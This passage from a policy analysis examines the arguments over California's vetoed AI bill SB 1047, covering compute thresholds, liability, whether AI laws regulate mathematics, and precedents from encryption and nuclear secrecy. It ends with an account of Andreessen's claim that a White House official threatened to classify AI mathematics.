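Midha, Y Combinator, the Chamber of Commerce, Ng and LeCun all used some form of the neutrality argument in the campaign against SB 1047. The claim that the bill would regulate mathematics was much less prominent. Meta, Google and OpenAI mainly raised objections that would apply equally to a costly law on another industry, such as shipping.

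### Would developers go to prison?

Y Combinator's letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The fear had some basis, because the bill at the time required sworn certifications and perjury is a felony in California. *Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post on From the New World, cites a state Senate committee that expected counties to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on incarceration because the bill expanded the crime of perjury.

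But Y Combinator's claim was false. Wiener pointed out that perjury requires a person to state under oath something they know to be false, as on a tax return, so an honest mistake does not qualify. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that the March version also had a clause for good-faith errors, under which a developer who wrongly but reasonably judged a model safe would remain in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days and stopped running the model until it had met the other requirements. NVCA wrote of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", which was fair as long as the misrepresentation was deliberate.

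In its August letter, a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, then made a stronger argument. Officers would have to swear to the size of the harms a model might cause and the risk that their precautions would fail, and nobody can state either precisely. The firm feared that prosecutors might charge an officer who had left out a remote but terrible possibility. That is unlikely, since the officer would have to know that the statement was false. The firm also predicted, more plausibly, that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless to readers.

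The dispute ended two weeks later, when Wiener removed the penalty of perjury from the bill. The annual statement still had to cover the same uncertain judgments, but the bill no longer attached any new criminal penalty to them.

### Would the bill reach start-ups?

Wiener wrote that start-ups were not covered, and Ramaswamy answered that the bill had no exemption for them. Ramaswamy was right about the text, because the bill applied according to the cost of a model, regardless of the company's age or size. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing power for one very large training run would have had the same duties as Google.

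Midha's evidence that this would be common is weak. He said that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and pointed out that many had raised more than that from investors. But a company can raise $200 million and spend it on salaries, offices and a dozen smaller models without training any single model that costs more than $100 million. Midha had also asked whether the cost of a model included data and researchers' pay. By the time his interview appeared, the bill counted only computing power, at cloud market prices.

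Ramaswamy's letter also misstates the rule on fine-tuning. It says that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Those three had been trained from scratch, for which the limit was 10^26, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached it. Ramaswamy also claims that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill did count lightly modified copies as "derivatives", but it put the duties on developers, whom the June text defined as people who trained a covered model or did a very large amount of fine-tuning.

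He was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning at the time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, which is more than most small companies could afford. That cost would have fallen as computing became cheaper, but the $10 million minimum added in August excluded fine-tuning that cost less than that.

SB 1047 left unclear whether companies could escape it by leaving California. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Ramaswamy found no requirement in the text that a developer do business in California, and the definition of a developer in the final version still lacks one. Companies would have had to wait for a court ruling, which might have limited the law to developers doing business in the state, as Wiener described, or to work done there.

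### Did developers have to prove that a model could never be misused?

Midha told founders that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazards in the bill, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), on the International Center for Law & Economics' website, described the requirement as a duty to guarantee, before training begins, that a model would not be misused.

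No version of the bill required that. The February text came closest. It required a developer to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability even after experts had tried to bring one out by modifying the model. This was a high standard, but it applied only to developers seeking an exemption. By the summer the standard was "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. The final text required reasonable care and listed what a court should consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors'. A company that took such care could owe no penalty even if a disaster followed.

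Wiener understated developers' liability under the bill. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June text allowed court orders and damages for an imminent risk to public safety as well as for actual harm. He also stressed that people could already sue any developer for negligence. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users often block such claims, and cited a California case on purely financial losses. The rule in that case would give little protection to a company sued by the families of people killed in an attack, who had no contract with it.

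Opponents had a stronger case on open-weight models. A developer who published a model's weights remained responsible for copies that strangers fine-tuned, up to the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could guarantee that much. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI's report that fine-tuning begins to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, so a user could alter a released model long before becoming responsible for it.

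The August amendments eased this burden. A developer would be responsible only for harms that its model had materially enabled, not for those an attacker could have caused as easily without it. Read literally, the bill's final definition of a derivative even excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, unless they had also combined the model with other software. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they still required developers to test for the effects of later modification.

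On the wording of the shutdown duty, a16z had the stronger argument. Wiener had written that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control. But Ramaswamy noticed that in the June text the words "controlled by a developer" qualified modified and unmodified copies, not the covered model itself. The Assembly committee had read the duty as Wiener did, and the final version added the missing words. Other amendments also addressed objections in the letter. Ramaswamy had warned that competitors might obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, and the final text exempted both the protocols and the audit reports from such requests.

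### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the number of computations needed to develop them, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any law to be based on empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

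Ng and NVCA had made the same complaint about deployment, and it is partly fair. A company that used a covered model only to summarise its email would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit. But a developer releasing a general model cannot know what each customer will use it for. The same model can summarise email for one customer and help another look for weaknesses in a power grid.

Newsom's point about small models conflicts with much of the opposition to the bill. Midha and Ramaswamy feared that the threshold would catch too many companies, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous models. A legislature that took his advice might well cover more developers than SB 1047 would have. He also asked for a law that could adapt, but did not mention that the bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027. He could have objected that the agency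 had no power to change the $100 million floor. The Assembly committee had warned that if training became cheap enough, dangerous models might fall below that floor, and the legislature would have to act again.

Newsom used neither slogan. He did not call models neutral or propose to exempt developers from liability, and his veto message did not mention perjury, vague terms, the Commerce Clause or open-weight models. He agreed with Wiener on some points, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, or that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. His position therefore differed from NetChoice's on the danger and from OpenAI's on who should regulate.

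Senator Wiener's office responded that the governor had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for going too far. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a poorly targeted law may burden harmless work and fail to address a real danger. But they are reasons for a better-targeted law on AI models, whereas opponents such as Midha had wanted no liability for model developers at all. Along with the veto, Newsom announced an advisory panel to prepare a scientific analysis of the risks for the legislature. According to California Compute, its members included Fei-Fei Li.

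## Do laws on AI models regulate mathematics?

Opponents of SB 1047 seldom said outright that it would regulate mathematics, but the futility, liberty and overbreadth arguments all depend on what laws on AI models apply to. "Mathematics" could mean a theorem, a published method, a file of weights, a training run or a product on sale. Biden's order, the AI Act and SB 1047 place duties on people who deal with weights, training runs and products, and do not regulate theorems or published methods.

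### From theorems to products

| | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A proof that a training algorithm settles on an answer | None |
| Published method | The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models | None |
| File of weights | The numbers a developer stores after training | Biden's order: report who holds them. AI Act and SB 1047: protect those of the most powerful models from theft. SB 1047: no release if an unreasonable risk remains |
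| Training run | Months of calculation in a data centre | Biden's order: report runs above the threshold. SB 1047: write a safety protocol first |
| Product on sale | A chatbot, or software that screens job applicants | AI Act: duties for the model's developer, and more for risky uses |

Under all three, a professor could teach the whole subject and a student could train a small model on a laptop without telling anyone.

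The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter" that training adjusts. The definition mattered chiefly because the bill required developers to report any theft or escape of the weights.

The slogan is closest to true for training runs. A training run consists of calculation, so a duty to write a safety plan before starting one is a duty on people who calculate. a16z's letter to Wiener correctly complained that SB 1047 would bind developers who never sold a model. Even a laboratory that trained a very large model out of curiosity would have needed a safety protocol. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by exempting research and development before a model reaches the market. SB 1047 would have imposed the duty only on calculation at an industrial scale, costing more than $100 million.

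One American rule did control files of weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The Macintosh and the iPhone

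a16z's interviewer, who told Midha that SB 1047 would have covered a 1990s Macintosh G4, had mistaken a total for a speed. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024), a law firm's summary of the bill, makes the same slip, so it was an easy mistake.

A G4 performed roughly 10^9 operations a second. To reach the bill's total at that rate, it would need

10^26 ÷ 10^9 = 10^17 seconds,

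or about 3 billion years. a16z's letter gives the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations a second, which reduces the time to about 200,000 years. Ten thousand AI accelerators, the specialised chips in large data centres, would need about 290 days if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

The Macintosh claim would be wrong even if the 10^26 threshold were in operations per second. A computer that fast would be 10^17 times as fast as a G4, and nobody has built anything close to it. SB 1047 did include one per-second figure, 10^20 operations, for the computing clusters whose operators would have had to check on their customers. That is the combined speed of a hundred billion G4s.

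The interviewer was probably half remembering a real episode. In 1999 Apple advertised the G4 as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon, because its speed put it above an export limit for supercomputers. That limit was indeed a speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, but it became outdated. Between 1998 and 2002 the government raised the threshold from 2,000 million to 190,000 million operations per second for sales that required notice to countries such as China and Russia. The a16z letter uses this precedent more carefully than the interview did, noting that the old restrictions would apply to today's smartphones.

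### How thresholds age

As chips got faster, the export limits came to cover ordinary computers as well as the exceptional ones officials had meant to restrict. A threshold for training compute can also cover too much, and at the same time miss models that it should cover.

Developers spend more on training every year, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in a16z's letter, fewer than 10 models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2021, and more than 40 had by 2023. Researchers also find better training methods, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less computing, which allows capable models to stay below the threshold.

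Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of the second trend. They first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, using the overlaps between the tests that different models had taken. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra computing buys and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared large and small models that the same company had trained in the same way, which gave 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

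At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later, which is below even the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The estimate is rough because it depends on three families of Meta's Llama models. One implies a twentyfold gain each year and the other two a fourfold or fivefold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. With an older estimate of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, the figure would be about 10^25 after two years.

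Anthropic has since disclosed, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. A reply to the post notes that because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the very largest may have used more. Public estimates of training compute had usually been too high, so outsiders would have misjudged which models a 10^26 threshold covered.

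In June 2024, Midha correctly predicted that models using far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match that year's 10^26 models. He concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt small developers, but this doesn't follow. A model that needs only 3 × 10^24 operations is below a threshold of 10^26, however capable it is, so its developer would have had no obligations. Rising budgets, rather than better methods, could still bring more models over the threshold.

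He would have been right about an earlier version of the bill. Until 5 June 2024, the California Legislature's text also covered models likely to perform as well on standard tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". As training became more efficient, smaller and cheaper models would have met that fixed standard. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared this result and that Wiener removed the clause to reassure them. The Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in April that the words "in 2024" were left over from drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. Without them the standard would probably have risen along with the technology, but they stayed in the bill until the whole clause was removed.

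The clause probably explains Midha's prediction, although he did not mention it. a16z published the interview, an edited version of a recent podcast, on 19 June, two weeks after the deletion, so founders read a warning about a version of the bill that no longer existed. Midha objected to a fixed FLOP count "or equivalent", which may refer to the old wording. But he and the interviewer also discussed the $100 million condition, which was part of the same amendments, and he said it had the same flaw.

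That amendment made the opposite error more likely. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi described it as the change that severely weakened the bill. Foley (2024), another law firm, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, so at first the two conditions covered nearly the same training runs. The state agency could reset the number of operations but not the dollar amount. If it had lowered the number to 10^25, which would cost about $10 million at the same price, hardly any of the additional runs would have cost enough to be covered. Wiener had given up the provision that kept pace with better methods, and Newsom then vetoed the bill partly because it might miss smaller models.

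SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a rule with only that threshold could miss capable models, and that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, out of scope. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than they do. He can't show this, since the other companies keep their figures secret.

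A lower compute threshold is easier to defend if the law also has a revenue test, because small companies are then exempt. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million for the heaviest duties. But a law with this exemption won't cover a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and such companies will exist if methods keep improving at anything like the present rate.

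Someone also has to revise the compute threshold, and a16z objected that SB 1047 gave the agency unchecked discretion to do so. It was reasonable to ask for criteria, but the firm also objected that the threshold would go out of date. A legislature can hardly satisfy both objections without giving up compute thresholds altogether, which is what Midha wanted.

### Can a government enforce such a law?

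Andreessen's contrast between AI and plutonium holds for published methods and weights, which nobody can withdraw. But an inspector can find a training run of 10^26 operations, because it needs ten thousand scarce chips, and the power to run them, for most of a year.

This answer weakens as methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then two years later fewer than 300 accelerators can do the work that once took ten thousand over the same 290 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing share of the world's computing or monitor a large share from the start. When Anthropic published its figures, backslashN worried that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to train dangerous models, which would undermine most proposals for international agreements based on counting chips.

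The futility argument is sound against any plan to keep a capability out of everyone's hands permanently. SB 1047 and the AI Act aimed only to make the first developers to reach a new capability check it for dangers before releasing it. That is enforceable while there are only a few such developers, all with large data centres, and it gives everyone else perhaps a year or two to prepare. Whether this justifies the burden of the law depends on how well they use the time and on whether a developer publishes the weights in the meantime.

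### Patents and bank models

American patent law generally does not allow anyone to patent mathematics itself. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary notation to another, because the patent would in effect have covered the formula itself. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the press. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable. The appeals court for patent cases applied this to AI in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), rejecting patents that only used standard machine learning to schedule broadcasts and live events.

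These cases give the slogan only limited support. They stop one person from owning a formula and charging everybody else for it, but don't prevent a legislature from regulating what people do with it. Nobody could patent the equation in *Diehr*, but a factory inspector could still have imposed safety rules on the press.

Bank supervisors have regulated mathematical models for decades. Under international rules from 1996, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed against trading losses, but only with its supervisor's approval. Each day the model estimated a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The supervisor compared these estimates with the bank's results over 250 trading days. An accurate model's estimates would be too low on two or three of those days. If the estimates were too low on four days or fewer, the bank multiplied its estimate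 by three to get its capital requirement. If they were too low on ten or more, the multiplier rose to four.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American bank supervisor issued guidance on banks' models, including any method that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into estimates. They expected banks to document their models, have them tested by people who had not built them, and keep checking them while in use. Much of this resembles what SB 1047 would have required of AI developers.

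A defender of the slogan can fairly answer that these rules apply to banks, which have chosen a heavily regulated business, and that an economist who publishes the same equations has no duty to the supervisor. The banking rules show that officials can require tests and records for a mathematical model when errors in it would hurt other people, but they are not a precedent for controlling who may publish one.

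### The encryption cases

The closest precedent on publication is the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper with equations, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read), and later in English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. They dropped the claim about the paper after he sued.

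The Commerce Department took over export controls on encryption in 1996. Under its rules, an author could export encryption code in a printed book without a licence, but needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk. Posting the code online usually counted as export. The department also reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan easily.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that the code was expression because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. American courts rarely allow such restraints, and this one lacked the usual safeguards. Officials could refuse any export that seemed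 contrary to national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case went to the president, and no court could review the decision.

The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel the protection given to speech. The strongest support for the slogan in the case is the majority's statement that it had "no doubt" that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would face scrutiny as a prior restraint.

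The majority, however, expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable translation of source code. It stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes. One of the two judges in the majority wrote separately that source code also has a functional purpose, and that the First Amendment does not protect its functional aspects.

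The decision was also short-lived. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that in September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. The three judges did decide that source code is protected speech, which is how EFF, the digital-rights group that backed Bernstein, summarises the case. But their opinion doesn't bind other courts because it was withdrawn.

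Similar rulings by other courts still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for Ohio and its neighbours held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule that targets what code does must serve a substantial public interest and not restrict much more speech than it needs to. This test is much easier to pass than the strict scrutiny that Paradis wants for language models.

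### Are weights speech?

One can argue for protecting weights as speech without claiming that they are mathematics. Researchers share weights so that others can study and build on them, as cryptographers did with code. Weights can also control a machine, as code can, but *Bernstein* and *Corley* both hold that code does not lose all protection for that reason.

However, hardly anyone can read weights. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer could follow it. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70b would fill 140 million pages at 500 weights per page, and someone who read them all would learn very little about what the model can do. In this respect, weights are more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority took no position.

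That reply is not enough on its own, because a film on a disk is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and it is plainly speech. A better distinction is that a film file always plays the film somebody made, while a language model writes new text in response to requests its developer may never have imagined. It is therefore hard to say what message, if any, the developer expresses through the weights. Paradis answers that the message lies in the choice of training texts. If so, his argument is stronger for a developer who chose the texts carefully than for one who took most of the public internet.

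The Supreme Court has given his argument some support, though neither its ruling nor a later one on chatbots was about weights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. But Justice Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company left the selection to an AI tool. Her doubt applies to weights too, because a training algorithm sets them and no person chooses any of them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output is speech.

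Even if courts fully protected weights as speech, whether a law survived would still depend largely on what it does. The encryption rules required permission to publish and left the decision to officials. SB 1047 did neither, but a company or university that wanted to publish its weights would have had a fairly strong argument that the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models restrained speech. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access has a weaker argument, since it is not trying to publish them.

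Disclosure rules raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could cite that ruling to challenge a requirement to publish its safety protocol. The state would reply that a protocol describes how a company tests its product, which is closer to a safety label than to an opinion on what counts as hate speech.

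## Did the US government threaten to classify the mathematics of AI?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz say it did. By their account, an official told them at a White House meeting in May 2024 that the government could classify parts of mathematics, as it had once classified nuclear physics. Nobody else at the meeting is publicly known to have confirmed or denied the remark. The Biden administration never issued any order of that kind.

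### How the story changed

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) told the story on 16 July in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode in which they explained why they were endorsing Donald Trump. They had argued to officials that regulating AI as a technology, and not by its applications, might mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. According to Hetzner's Fortune report, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, Andreessen then gave an official's reply, which he called "verbatim". The official said the government had made whole areas of physics state secrets in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that the government could do this again for AI and would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". The phrase about linear algebra "being declared a state secret" was Andreessen's own description of what he could not tolerate.

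In the version Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that December, the official said that branches of physics had become secret during the Cold War and stopped advancing, and that the government would do the same to the mathematics beneath AI if it decided it had to. A month later Andreessen gave the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat a shorter version, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints. In that version, the official said only that the government had classified areas of physics and would do so again "if we need to do that for math or A.I."

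At most one of these versions can be an exact quotation. All of them include the comparison with physics, which supports Andreessen's account. But in the July version the official seems to describe a policy for any mathematics the government dislikes, while in the later versions he describes a power held in reserve.

Horowitz's own version is milder still. He told AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, that he himself had argued that AI is math at its core, so restricting models means outlawing some math, or too much of it. The official answered "Yes, we can do that", a claim about what the government is able to do, and said that it had done so with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the work was still classified.

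In each account that gives both sides of the exchange, an investor brings up mathematics and the official replies. Andreessen told Douthat that he had asked how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was "just math and code on the internet". So the best-known evidence that officials wanted to regulate mathematics is one official's reply to the slogan that AI is just math. The official may have been announcing a plan or refusing to concede a point in an argument. An investor in AI companies had reason to worry either way, because a White House official who thinks he can make a field of research secret might one day try.

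None of the versions identifies who made the remark. Andreessen told Douthat that he had met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". The July podcast, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, lists Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, among the officials the two men met, but does not attribute the remark to either.

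Andreessen's account of the threat to start-ups changed more. According to Hetzner, he warned in July that Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", and asked whether officials failed to understand this or were setting up a cartel on purpose. In December he told Weiss that officials had said they expected two or three big companies to work closely with the government, and had told him outright not to fund AI start-ups. In the January version, an official says "There will be no start-ups".

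If officials had said that in May, Andreessen would have had little reason to ask in July whether they knew what they were doing. The question may have been rhetorical, and he may have kept the bluntest remarks to himself until after the election. Still, the discrepancy makes his claim about start-ups less reliable than his claim about classification, which he made from the beginning.

His account of what the meeting led to also varies. In November 2024, Joe Rogan asked him what one does after leaving such a meeting, and he answered, "You endorse Donald Trump". Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024) reproduces the clip. In July he had called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". The meeting and the tax could both have mattered to him.

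### What other people have said

TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration*, published after the Weiss interview, noted that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how the others would recall the conversation. It added that the administration's public measures had been less drastic than those he described.

Sam Altman disputed the claim that the government planned to let only a few companies build AI, under its orders. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies and had heard "never anything like that", according to TechCrunch. His company, OpenAI, would have been an obvious member of such a group, so he was well placed to know of a plan but also had a reason to deny one. He was describing his own meetings, though, and did not discuss classification.

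The fullest response from an official came in March 2025, when Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein played a recording of Andreessen's account and asked whether Buchanan had been part of that conversation. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once but wasn't sure whether that was the meeting Andreessen described. He recalled Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition. He did not say whether anyone had made the statements Andreessen reported, but cited the administration's record, including a long section on competition in the executive order and a memo that told agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors.

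The recording stopped at the line about start-ups, just before the exchange about physics. Neither Klein nor Buchanan brought up classification, so the interview isn't evidence for or against that part of the story.

Klein suggested how such a conversation might have arisen. Some people who worry about AI safety believe that governments will eventually have to control the most powerful models, which would be impossible if anyone could download the weights. Klein had heard this from safety advocates but not from the administration. Buchanan granted that the economics of building ever larger models favoured big companies, but said the administration had pushed against that. If an official had speculated along these lines in May 2024, Andreessen could have mistaken a forecast for a plan. That would explain the remarks about start-ups better than the one about physics, which is hard to mistake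 for a forecast.

### What happened to physics

The comparison with physics has a real basis. Scientists themselves began the secrecy when a group led by Leo Szilard agreed in 1939 and 1940 to withhold results that might help someone build an atomic bomb. Glenn Seaborg's group later sent two letters about its discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021). Wellerstein stresses in *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States* that physicists had a lasting influence on secrecy policy, as both its designers and its critics.

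Congress made the system permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a legal category called "restricted data", which D’Agostino (2021) describes as information about nuclear weapons, fissile material and nuclear energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it.

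For some years the category covered large areas of research. Much of reactor physics remained secret until the mid-1950s. American work on controlled fusion, the attempt to get power from the reaction that drives the sun, began in secret in the early 1950s and stayed secret until 1958. Fusion best supports Andreessen's story, since outsiders could have said that a field had gone dark. But government laboratories continued the research and then published it.

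Other evidence suggests that the US government kept an enormous amount of information secret and was slow to loosen its restrictions. The historian Peter Galison's *Removing Knowledge* reports that the government added a net 250 million classified pages in one year, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages. The classified pages cover far more than science, including military and intelligence files. Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath* reports that many scientists and policy analysts complained that the restrictions on research had outlasted their Cold War justification.

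Even so, no whole branch of physics disappeared from public view. The government classified bomb design and uranium enrichment methods, and much of that knowledge is still secret. But university physicists kept publishing on the atomic nucleus and elementary particles throughout the Cold War, and developed most of modern particle theory in open journals.

Horowitz wonders whether the government classified a discovery that would have made it possible to solve today's unsolved problems, though he says he doesn't know what it classified. American secrecy laws could not have held back CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. CERN publishes its results, and its physicists face the same unsolved problems.

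### Could the law reach AI?

The government tested the idea of born secrets against a private publisher in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified documents and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked publication because he found that the article disclosed concepts never before revealed together. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar material, and the magazine printed the article in November.

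No appeals court ruled, so Warren's decision does not bind other judges. But *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that his reasoning could extend to an AI model. If a model put together sensitive nuclear information in a new way, the government might assume the developer had reason to believe that the information could be used to harm the United States, without examining what the developer intended.

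This is probably the strongest legal basis for a threat like the one Andreessen reports. It would let the government act against a model because of what the model reveals about nuclear weapons, but it would not cover matrix multiplication or a better method of training a chatbot.

A second law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, comes closer to covering mathematics. It lets the patent office order an inventor to keep a private invention secret if a defence agency believes that publishing it would harm national security. In 1978 the office issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. It withdrew the order about two months later, after he and his university protested. Officials have thus been willing to suppress privately developed work that involved a good deal of mathematics, but the law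 doesn't let them restrict people who publish without seeking a patent.

The ordinary rules for classifying information were narrower than either law. The executive order in force in 2024 applied only to information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and it barred officials from classifying basic research with no clear relation to national security. The administration would have needed Congress to pass an AI law like the Atomic Energy Act to make algorithms from universities and start-ups secret in general, and that law would have faced the same constitutional objections as the controls on encryption.

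Classification would also have been harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy, because the government paid for the bomb and employed the people who built it. In January 2025, Sullivan, one of the officials the investors had met, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI, unlike atomic weapons, was developing in private companies, outside government and its security clearances.

Classifying new training methods would be more realistic than classifying linear algebra, and companies already try to keep their methods from competitors. Buchanan told Klein that some of these techniques are discussed at San Francisco house parties.

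Horowitz thinks that nuclear secrecy achieved nothing, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb anyway, down to the trigger mechanism. The theft shows that secrets leak, but publishing the design could still have done more harm, because other countries might have used it too.

### What the administration did

The administration's public actions bore little resemblance to the alleged threat. Buchanan said the closest the order came to regulation was requiring developers to report safety tests, and that some chief executives estimated this took one employee a day. He also said the leading developers did not know the requirement was coming and were not all pleased by it, which is evidence against the charge that they had asked for it. Companies worked voluntarily with the AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up to study dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

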